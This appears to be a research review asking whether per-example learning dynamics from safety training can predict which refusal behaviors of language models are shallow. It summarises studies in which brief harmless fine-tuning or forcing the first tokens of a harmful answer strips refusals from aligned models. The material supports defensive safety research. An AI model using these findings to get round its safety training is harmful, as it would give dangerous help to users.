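# Per-example learning dynamics as a test for shallowly learned safety behaviors

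## Safety training, shallow behaviors and how their fragility is measured

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, to avoid stereotyping people and to avoid doing harm in other ways. The response patterns it produces are called safety behaviors. Some of them can be lost when a user trains the finished model a little further, even on harmless material such as general instructions or school arithmetic, so that the model answers requests it used to refuse. A shallow behavior is one that appears on the tested prompts, and so can look exactly like a durable one at release, but fails after a small change to the prompt or to the model's weights.

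During training, a developer can log when the model learned each example, whether it later forgot the example, how hard the example was and which later outputs the example influenced. Researchers call the study of these records learning dynamics, and they developed most of the methods on image classifiers and small text classifiers. It is still an open question whether developers can use the same records from safety training to predict which safety behaviors will disappear.

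### How a model acquires a safety behavior

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights until the token that actually comes next tends to get a high probability. The result is called a base model, and it can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful instructions.

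Training adjusts the weights using the loss, a number for how badly the model did on an example. For text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct tokens, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident mistake. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. One training step moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. An epoch is a full pass through the dataset, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. Running an example through successive checkpoints and comparing the answers shows when the model learned it.

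Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset holds prompts together with the answers the developer wants. For safety that means a harmful prompt $x$ and a refusal $r$, and Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, write the loss, averaged over the dataset, as

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_{t+1} \mid x, r_{:t})$$

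where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the weights $\theta$ and $r_{:t}$ stands for the first $t$ tokens of the refusal. On paper, the fiftieth token of a refusal counts as much as the first.

Preference training works from comparisons between answers instead. In the reward-based version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjusts the language model so that the answers it writes earn a higher reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Each example holds a prompt, a preferred answer $r$ (the refusal) and a rejected answer $h$ (the harmful one), and the loss is

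$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. The loss falls as the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's probability rises relative to its value under $p_{\text{base}}$.

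A customer who later adapts the model to legal letters uses the same kind of procedure that instilled the safety behavior, but on other data, and this can remove the behavior.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

The word "shallow" covers three different faults. One concerns where in the answer the behavior sits. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained ("aligned") Llama and Gemma models with their base models, token by token. They took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer $y$ to each. Then they fed those answers to both models and computed, at each position $k$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

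$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, in other words, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

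Two simpler experiments support the same conclusion. The Llama-2-7B base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 5.4% when the researchers forced its answers to open with "I cannot fulfill". When they started the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat off with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens. Lyu and colleagues define alignment as shallow if the model's next-token probabilities match the training data up to some early position and barely differ from the base model's after some later one. The later probabilities probably change little because a base model can already finish a refusal that it has begun.

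A behavior can also be a narrow response to surface features of the prompt. A model may refuse because the prompt contains the word "kill", even when the user wants to kill a frozen computer process. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. When Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) added alarming keywords to harmless prompts in *Safety Offset Learning*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused between 33% and 100% of them, depending on the number and position of the keywords. Surface cues are therefore enough to trigger a refusal, though the model may also use other information when a request is truly dangerous.

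Finally, a behavior can be shallow in that later training easily overwrites it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and helpful answers, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

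Later models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs raised the share of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two teams used different training settings and judges, so the larger increase here doesn't prove that newer models are more fragile.

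These faults can occur separately. Qi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which extended the effect of safety training deep into the answer. Harmful continuations after five forced tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. But the model was only slightly more resistant to later fine-tuning, and harmful data still made it unsafe. A refusal that depends on the first few tokens can also survive fine-tuning. Training on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, raised harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama-2-7B-Chat but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in a Gemma model, although the effect of safety training was concentrated on early tokens in both families.

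Token depth still affects how easily later training overwrites a refusal. When the same researchers changed the fine-tuning loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples left it giving harmful answers 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%. Token depth therefore helps explain how later training undoes a refusal, but it is a poor predictor of whether a given dataset will do so. For surface cues, the separation between shallowness and ease of overwriting is inferred rather than measured. A model that refuses anything containing the word "poison" might keep doing so through a lot of further training.

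### Fragility as an outcome

Fragility means how much a behavior weakens under a stated later change, here usually further fine-tuning on harmless data. To measure it, a researcher needs a set of prompts, a way of sampling answers and a judge, typically another language model, that sorts the answers into safe and unsafe. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the underlying quantity a compact form:

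$$S_J(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim p,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[J(x, y) = 1\big]$$

The safety score $S_J(\theta)$ of a model with weights $\theta$ is the probability that the judge $J$ accepts the model's answer $y$ to a randomly drawn prompt $x$. If the weights are $\theta_0$ after safety training and $\theta_1$ after a later change, fragility is the drop $S_J(\theta_0) - S_J(\theta_1)$, and retention is the surviving share, $S_J(\theta_1)/S_J(\theta_0)$. In the Llama-3.1 experiment of Guo and colleagues, safe answers fell from 93.8% to 24.6%, a drop of 69.2 points and a retention of about 26%.

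That figure can only be interpreted together with the later change that produced it. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Afterwards, 2.4% of answers were unsafe, fewer than before any fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, LoRA raised the share to 44.8%. The effect also depends on the content of the data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers it had written itself. The resulting model was far less harmful than the same model trained on answers written by others to the same questions.

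Harmless fine-tuning does not always lower measured safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets. Qwen-3-4B's share of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school arithmetic. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer on one benchmark of harmful prompts and less safe on another. All of these runs used LoRA, which may partly explain why the results differ from the steep safety losses that other teams report.

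The judge can also mislabel replies. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-4B replied to many safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of those replies unsafe. These labels would suggest that the model had become less safe, when it had actually lost the ability to write a sentence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that refusal and safety are different measurements. A model can respond to a dangerous prompt by explaining the risks, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. In the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal and safety measures often moved in opposite directions during fine-tuning.

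Harmfulness scores also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated a fine-tuning run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even repeated tests of one unchanged model gave different scores.

Huang and colleagues separate sampling error within a single test, which shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, from judge error, which collecting more answers does not reduce. If half the answers are safe, 1,000 independent answers give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. They had 44 prompts for emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples), and 44 answers give a standard error of about 7.5 points.

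A large drop also does not mean that the weights have lost the behavior entirely, because fragility in this sense describes a model's answers at a given moment. After training on 100 harmless examples caused the collapse, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to 0%.

### What a useful score has to do

During safety training, a researcher computes a score for each training example, and these scores are fixed when safety training ends. After the model is later changed, the researcher measures how well the safety behaviors survived. A score is a diagnostic if it predicts that measurement. Because scores are computed for examples but fragility is measured for behaviors, a study also needs a rule that connects them, such as averaging the scores of all the examples that teach one behavior.

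Huang and colleagues ran their experiments in this order, though for a different purpose. They started with base models, gave them some instruction-following training, ran the safety training themselves and then trained the models in the opposite direction. A finished chat model would not work, because its developer has usually kept the safety training private. Qi and colleagues could not rerun the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat for this reason, and without the training run there are no per-example records to test.

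Three statistics are common for grading such predictions. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the outcomes, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, with values near 0 if they are unrelated. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that a fitted line accounts for, from 0 to 1. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no outcomes. Here it is the chance that a randomly picked behavior that disappeared had a higher warning score than a randomly picked one that survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

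Wang and colleagues found that a plausible predictor of harmful compliance after fine-tuning performed poorly. They fine-tuned a model on nine versions of a harmless dataset and compared how often it had refused the training prompts beforehand with how often it later complied with harmful requests. The rank correlation was 0.10. With only nine versions, chance alone gives a correlation beyond ±0.7 about one time in twenty, so this result proves little, and so would a strong correlation over a handful of behaviors.

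A score that takes effort to record should beat both chance and measures anyone can look up, above all the starting refusal rate. Guo and colleagues tested three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the released model, one trained on 256 extra safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. The figures are percentages of unsafe answers before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar dataset.

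| Version | Before | Llama, Alpaca | Llama, Dolly | Qwen, Alpaca | Qwen, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 (Llama), 7.3 (Qwen) | 75.4 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 79.6 |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 67.8 |

Judging by starting refusal rate, the two versions with extra training should be equally durable, and both should be more durable than the released model. But the version with 256 extra examples ended worst in all four tests. Starting refusal rate is a weak alternative predictor here, partly because it cannot distinguish between models that have both reached 100%.

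Counting the safety examples is another simple baseline, and it does better. Between the two versions with extra training, the one with more safety examples did better every time, so a per-example score that only tracked the amount of safety data would add nothing to the count. Some of these gaps are only four or five points, smaller than the spread Fraser and colleagues saw between random seeds, and each figure averages only two runs. A score cannot predict differences that do not repeat, so a fair test needs several later training runs for every behavior. It also needs a comparison with measurements of the finished model, such as the curvature of its loss or its internal activations, since these require no training records.

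## Forgetting events, learning speed and second-split forgetting

The simplest record of a training example is a row of ones and zeros, showing whether the model got the example right (1) or wrong (0) at each checkpoint. Three scores summarize such rows. The number of forgetting events is the number of times a right answer turned wrong. Learning speed is the fraction of checkpoints with a right answer. Second-split forgetting time is how long a right answer lasts after training switches to other data. All three scores come from work on classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes, so checking an answer takes no judgment.

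### Counting forgetting events

A neural network that trains on one task and then on another often loses much of its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) asked whether the same thing happens on a small scale within a single task, since each batch of examples acts a little like a new task.

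Let $\text{acc}_i^t$ be 1 if the network classifies example $i$ correctly after $t$ updates of its weights, and 0 if not. A forgetting event happens whenever

$$\text{acc}_i^t > \text{acc}_i^{t+1}$$

that is, whenever a 1 gives way to a 0. An example is "unforgettable" if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. Examples that the network never learns do not qualify, and for ranking purposes Toneva and colleagues treat their count as infinite.

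Testing every example after every update would take far too much computation, so the counting algorithm tests an example only when it comes up for training. For each example, the program keeps a counter and the last test result, both starting at zero. When the example appears in a batch, the program tests the current network on it, adds one to the counter if the last result was 1 and the new one is 0, and stores the new result. Then the network trains on the batch. The program therefore tests each example once per epoch. It misses any flips between tests, so the count is a lower bound.

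Harder datasets had a smaller share of unforgettable examples. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images were unforgettable in all five runs with different random seeds. The share fell to 75.3% when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. It was 31.3% for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and 7.6% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many images of each.

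These counts are mostly not noise. Per-image counts had an average correlation of 0.89 across CIFAR-10 runs. As a check, the researchers applied shuffled versions of the real updates to a copy of the network, moving its weights by similar amounts but in random directions. No image was forgotten more than twice in that copy.

The unforgettable images were largely redundant. Toneva and colleagues deleted CIFAR-10 images from the training set, starting with those forgotten least often, and retrained the network from scratch on the rest. The network did about as well on new images with 30% of the training set removed, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points with 35% removed. Deleting images at random hurt accuracy quickly. A plausible reason for the redundancy is that an ordinary photograph of a plane against a clear sky has many near neighbors in the training set, so the network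 can learn the same thing from them when that photograph is deleted. Those neighbors would also explain why the network never forgets it.

The experiment most relevant to fragility measured how much a network forgot when it was later trained on other images. The researchers drew 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one, and trained a network on the two groups in alternation, 20 epochs at a time. When training moved to the never-forgotten group, accuracy on the other group dropped sharply, more than it did for a random set of images in the same role. When training moved the other way, accuracy on the never-forgotten images fell very little. The count of forgetting events from one training run therefore separated images on which accuracy would fall during later training from images on which it would mostly hold.

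But the experiment varied two things at once. The network trained on easy images after the fragile ones and on hard images after the durable ones. Toneva and colleagues suggest that hard images "support" the easy ones, so some of the durability may come from the later data rather than from the images themselves.

High counts also seemed to expose wrong labels. When the researchers changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10 at random, the most-forgotten images were mislabeled ones, and no mislabeled image was unforgettable. But Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that the count detected mislabeled examples poorly. With 10% wrong labels, its AUC was 0.58 on CIFAR-10, little better than guessing, and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, worse than guessing. They suspect that the network learns many mislabeled examples so late that it has little time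 left to forget them. The two findings are compatible, since the very top of a ranking can be full of wrong labels while many more are near the bottom. In safety training, a behavior that the model picked up in the final epoch would have a forgetting count of zero, the same as one it learned early and never forgot.

Short training runs make the problem worse. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and their ranking of images was usable after 25 epochs and settled after about 75. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) also objects that scores based on forgetting take a long time to accumulate. Language models often get only a few epochs of fine-tuning, and in a one-epoch run the algorithm tests each example once, so every count is zero. To get counts for safety examples, a researcher would have to test all of them at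 many checkpoints and have a judge decide whether each free-form reply was right.

### Learning speed

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, use a score that does not need the model to forget anything during the first round of training. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$,

$$\text{learning speed}(x, y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathbb{1}\big[f^e(x) = y\big]$$

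where $E$ is the number of epochs, $f^e$ is the network after epoch $e$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A network that masters an example early gets it right for more epochs, so the example's learning speed is higher. The score adapts one from *Let's Agree to Agree*, a 2020 paper by Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, which averages over many networks instead of over the epochs of one.

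Take an example with the record 0 1 1 0 1 1 over six epochs. The only place where a 1 gives way to a 0 is between the third and fourth epochs, so it has one forgetting event. It has four right answers out of six, so its learning speed is 4/6, or about 0.67. Other records reach the same speed by different routes:

| Record | Right answers | Learning speed | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
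| 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 2 |

In the record 0 0 1 1 1 1, the network learned the example in the third epoch and kept it. In 1 0 1 0 1 1, it got the example right in the first epoch but forgot it twice. Both records have the same learning speed, because that score depends on how many epochs the network was right and ignores their order. In practice, scores for learning speed and forgetting overlap only partly. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between how late a network first learned an image and how often it forgot that image.

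Hacohen and Tuytelaars studied how learning speed relates to later forgetting by splitting CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50 classes each. They trained ten networks for 100 epochs on one task, then for 100 epochs on the other with no further images from the first. Throughout training, they recorded which first-task images each network classified correctly, including test images. Accuracy on the first task fell sharply after the switch. The networks tended to forget the images they had learned slowly immediately after the switch, but still classified most of the quickly learned ones correctly at the end.

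The main result is a correlation of 0.995 between learning speed and remembering. For every test image, the researchers calculated the learning speed averaged over the ten networks and the percentage of networks that remembered the image. They then grouped images with similar percentages and averaged the speeds within each group. With ten networks, the percentage can take only eleven values, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, so the correlation is calculated from roughly eleven averages rather than thousands of individual images.

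Averaging removes the scatter between individual examples, which is what makes a single example hard to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average learning speeds of the eleven groups rise evenly from 0.30 to 0.80, that each group has equally many images, and that speeds within a group have a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation is then 1 for the group averages but only about 0.62 across single images, so learning speed accounts for less than 40% of the variation in how many networks remember an image. The true figure for CIFAR-100 could be higher or lower, but it cannot be calculated from the correlation of 0.995 between group averages alone. Prediction would be harder still for a single network, because its random seed also matters.

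The definition of remembering also adds to the correlation. An image counts as remembered if a network classifies it correctly at the end of both tasks. An image that the network never learned has a learning speed near zero and counts as not remembered, even though the network had nothing to forget. A study of fragility needs to exclude such cases.

The pattern itself held up in other tests. Hacohen and Tuytelaars found it again in CIFAR-10, in part of TinyImageNet, a larger image collection, and in networks with a half and a quarter of the original width and depth. It also persisted when the networks kept training on a stored sample of first-task images during the second task. With a larger sample, they retained images that they had learned more slowly. The revised paper, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), makes the milder claim that networks are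 less prone to forget examples that they learned more quickly.

The researchers also used the score to choose which images to store. Before drawing the sample, they removed the fastest-learned and slowest-learned images from the pool, reasoning that a network will remember the easiest images and forget the hardest whether or not they are stored. On CIFAR-10 split into two tasks, with 4% of the data stored, this raised average accuracy from 87.7% to 89.0%, a small gain that came only from changing which images were stored.

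It is less certain that the rule holds for any later task. Hacohen and Tuytelaars write that it does, but their evidence is indirect. They followed the same first task with other photographs, with a task of recognizing how far an image had been rotated, and with photographs under random labels. In each case, roughly the same mixture of quickly and slowly learned images worked best in the store of images to practice. This result concerns which images are best to practice, not the order in which a network forgets them. The uncertainty matters for safety behaviors because their retention varies greatly with the data and method of the later fine-tuning.

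Measuring learning speed also requires repeated passes through the data. Hacohen and Tuytelaars note that their method does not work when a network sees each example only once, and that the estimate improves with more epochs.

### Second-split forgetting time

Maini and colleagues observe how long an example lasts directly, in a second round of training. They divide a dataset at random into two equal halves, $A$ and $B$. They train a network on $A$ until it classifies every example in $A$ correctly, then continue training the same network on $B$ alone. After each epoch on $B$, they test it on the examples from $A$. The second-split forgetting time of example $i$ is

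$$\text{ssft}_i = \min\big\{t^* : \hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq y_i \text{ for all } t \geq t^*\big\}$$

where $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the network's answer after $t$ epochs on $B$ and $y_i$ is the label that the example had in training. In words, it is the first epoch from which the answer is wrong for good. An example with the record 1 1 0 1 0 0 during the second round has a forgetting time of 5, because the network recovers from its mistake in epoch 3 but not from the one in epoch 5. Many examples never reach such a point.

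The purpose of the score was to separate examples that are hard for different reasons. Maini and colleagues looked at three kinds:

- A mislabeled example has the wrong label, such as a photograph of a frog with the label "horse".
- A rare example has the right label but belongs to a type with very few members in the dataset.
- A complex example has the right label and plenty of company, but the pattern that identifies its class is difficult to learn.

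A network can be slow to learn correctly labeled examples as well as mislabeled ones. When a network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, it learned a large share of the mislabeled images at the same time as correctly labeled ones. After training moved to the second half of the data, the network quickly forgot the mislabeled images but never forgot a large share of the correctly labeled ones.

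To study complex examples, the researchers mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with the much simpler MNIST digits. The network learned many of the photographs as slowly as mislabeled images, but it forgot the mislabeled images and retained the correctly labeled photographs. To study rare examples, they built a dataset from CIFAR-100 in which the types within each class ranged from 500 members down to about 30. The network learned the rarer types later, but a type's rarity had little to do with when the network forgot it.

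A simplified theory shows how these differences can arise. It concerns a linear classifier with two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$. The classifier multiplies an input $x$ by a list of weights $w$ and answers with the sign of the result. Each input consists of a pattern typical of its group plus random noise, and the patterns of different groups have nothing in common. For an example with training label $y$, define the score $a = y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is positive while the classifier still gives that label. After $T$ epochs on $A$, a mislabeled example and a rare one both have a score of roughly $\log T$. Leaving out some constants, training on $B$ then changes the scores to

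$$a_{\text{mislabeled}} \approx \log T + \text{noise} - k\mu^2 B_1$$

$$a_{\text{rare}} \approx \log T + \text{noise}$$

Here $k\mu^2$ measures the strength of a group's pattern, and $B_1$ is the total weight training has so far given to the examples in $B$ that come from the mislabeled example's group.

The outcomes differ because of the extra term. $B$ contains many correctly labeled members of the mislabeled example's group, which push the classifier toward the true label, so the example's score falls steadily and soon turns negative. No example in $B$ shares the rare example's pattern, so its score only drifts with the accumulating noise, and after unlimited training the classifier's answer is close to a coin flip. The theory represents a complex example as one with a weaker pattern. Correctly labeled members of its group in $B$ keep pushing the classifier toward the right label, so the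 classifier stays right about it with high probability however long training lasts.

The starting score grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so doubling the length of the first round adds the same small amount, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whether training goes from 10 epochs to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. In this model, therefore, longer training makes an example durable only slowly. The proofs assume a clean second half and many more input dimensions than examples, conditions that a real network may not meet.

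Forgetting time detected wrong labels well but was not always the best score. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 0.94, against 0.90 for a count of the epochs in which the model classified an example correctly, which ranks examples exactly as learning speed does. On CIFAR-100, forgetting time scored 0.87 and the count scored 0.90. The scores differed more clearly in which correctly labelled examples they also flagged. When the researchers deleted the latest-learned images from a clean copy of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell more than when they deleted images at random, presumably because the latest-learned images included rare but useful ones. Deleting the first-forgotten images reduced accuracy less than deleting at random.

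The method also works on text. Maini and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. They list ten of the sentences BERT had forgotten by the third epoch of the second round, and all ten were mislabeled. One was "Lacks depth", which the dataset labeled positive.

The examples a network forgets early can also reveal a shortcut. A network that had learned to tell horses from airplanes soon forgot planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, which suggests that it had relied on the background, a surface cue, more than on the object. By analogy, a model with a shallow safety behavior, such as refusing mainly because of alarming words, might first lose its refusals of dangerous requests that contain no such words, although the experiment did not test refusals.

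Forgetting time depends on the settings of the second round of training. If the learning rate is so low that each step barely changes the weights, the network can fit $B$ while forgetting almost nothing from $A$, and forgetting times no longer distinguish the examples. The network may also forget everything if the rate is very high. Within a reasonable range, forgetting times were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between random seeds and 0.6 between two network designs. Forgetting time also fails to identify mislabeled examples from rare groups. In a simulation, the network forgot these about as slowly as other rare examples, because $B$ contained almost no examples that would correct them.

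Another drawback of the score as a diagnostic for safety training is that forgetting time requires a second round of training, whereas learning speed is known when safety training ends. The second round is in effect a small trial of the later change. It could still save effort if one such trial predicted the effects of many kinds of fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues drew both halves of their data from the same dataset, so their results do not show whether it would.

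### What the results predict for safety behaviors

The two later studies seem to disagree about complex examples. Hacohen and Tuytelaars conclude that networks forget complex examples before simple ones, while Maini and colleagues found that networks learn complex examples slowly but tend not to forget them. The difference probably comes from the data used in later training. In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, the second half of the data contained more examples of the same kinds, so training continued to reinforce what the network had learned. Hacohen and Tuytelaars switched to classes that the network had not seen, so training no longer reinforced the slow-learned examples. If so, late learning is a warning sign mainly when the later data do not cover the old skill.

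Harmless fine-tuning usually fits that description, since a dataset of general instructions or school arithmetic contains few refusals, if any. The natural prediction is that, among the behaviors present at the end of safety training, the ones the model learned last will have the lowest retention. The linear theory suggests that retention also depends on the later data. A refusal should fade slowly, like the rare example, if the later data are unrelated to it, but quickly, like the mislabeled example, if they teach the model to comply with requests that resemble the harmful ones. Two refusals with the same learning speed could therefore be forgotten at very different rates.

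The rule may not carry over intact. It holds only weakly in language models, and fixed refusals look like an exception, because a model can learn them early and still lose them easily. The model may also have only half learned a late-learned behavior when training stopped, and predictors of forgetting can fail in that case. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested a warning signal computed from the gradients and curvature of an old and a new image task. The signal's rank correlation with forgetting was between 0.70 and 0.81 when the network had learned the old task well and forgetting was slow, but −0.12 when the network had reached only 78% accuracy on the old tasks. Kwapong compared whole tasks rather than single examples, but safety training that ends early could leave some behaviors in the same half-learned state.

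Toneva, Hacohen, Maini and their colleagues trained networks to classify images and film reviews. They did not test any safety behavior, so the prediction that late-learned safety behaviors are fragile is an inference from their results.

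## Difficulty scores from confidence, margins and gradients

A row of ones and zeros doesn't show how close each answer was to changing. With two possible labels, a network gets a 1 whether it gives the right label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, although a much smaller change would undo the first answer. A difficulty score measures how hard one example is for a model, and most such scores use this finer information. Researchers published the best-known ones in 2020 and 2021, mainly to find wrong labels and shrink training sets. By 2025 others were applying the idea to preference data, which brings it closer to safety training.

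### Confidence and variability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa-large on four text-classification datasets and logged the probability it gave to each example's correct label after every epoch. If $p_{i,e}$ is that probability for example $i$ after epoch $e$, and there are $E$ epochs, their two scores are

$$c_i = \frac{p_{i,1} + \dots + p_{i,E}}{E} \qquad\qquad v_i = \sqrt{\frac{(p_{i,1} - c_i)^2 + \dots + (p_{i,E} - c_i)^2}{E}}$$

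The first quantity, confidence, is the average probability of the correct label. The second, variability, is the standard deviation of that probability across epochs. Here are three invented examples over five epochs:

| Example | Probability of the correct label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.75, 0.20, 0.85, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
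| Hard | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

For the ambiguous example, the five probabilities differ from their average by −0.20, 0.25, −0.30, 0.35 and −0.10. The squares of these differences add up to 0.325. Dividing by five gives 0.065, and the square root of that is about 0.25.

Plotting every example by these two numbers gives a map of the dataset. Most examples sit in the corner with high confidence and low variability, which Swayamdipta and colleagues call easy to learn. Examples with low values of both are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous. The "ambiguous" label can mislead because the standard deviation ignores the order of the epochs. An example that climbs steadily through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.50 and a variability of 0.28, nearly the same as the example that kept wavering. The difference between them matters for predicting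 fragility, because the model learned the steadily climbing example late but never settled on the wavering one.

The researchers then trained new models on one third of WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about everyday situations. They tested them on held-out WinoGrande questions and on WSC, a similar test from an independent source. Models trained on the highest-confidence third scored 69.4% on WinoGrande and 83.9% on WSC, worse than those trained on a random third (73.3% and 85.6%). Models trained on the most ambiguous third scored 78.7% and 87.6%, and their WSC score beat the 86.0% from training on all the data. If safety data behave in the same way, a dataset of mostly blatantly harmful requests would teach a model little about refusing less obvious ones. Easy examples are still useful, since models trained only on the most ambiguous examples did no better than always giving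 the most common answer when those examples made up less than a quarter of WinoGrande.

### Area under the margin

A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, took the logit of an example's assigned label, subtracted the largest of the other logits and averaged the result over $T$ epochs:

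$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

If a photograph of a bird is labeled "dog", its own gradient pushes the network toward "dog", while the gradients of the correctly labeled birds push it toward "bird". The "dog" logit stays below the "bird" logit for most of training, so the area under the margin (AUM) is negative. A photograph of an unusual breed of dog also has a low margin early in training, but no large group of similar images pushes the network away from its label.

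The cutoff between the two varies by dataset. To find it, Pleiss and colleagues moved a random sample of images into an invented extra class. The network can only memorize these, so their margins indicate what to expect from mislabeled images. The method flags any other image whose AUM is no higher than the sample's 99th percentile. On the standard CIFAR-100 training set, it flagged 13% of the images, and removing them lowered the error on new images from 33.0% to 31.8%.

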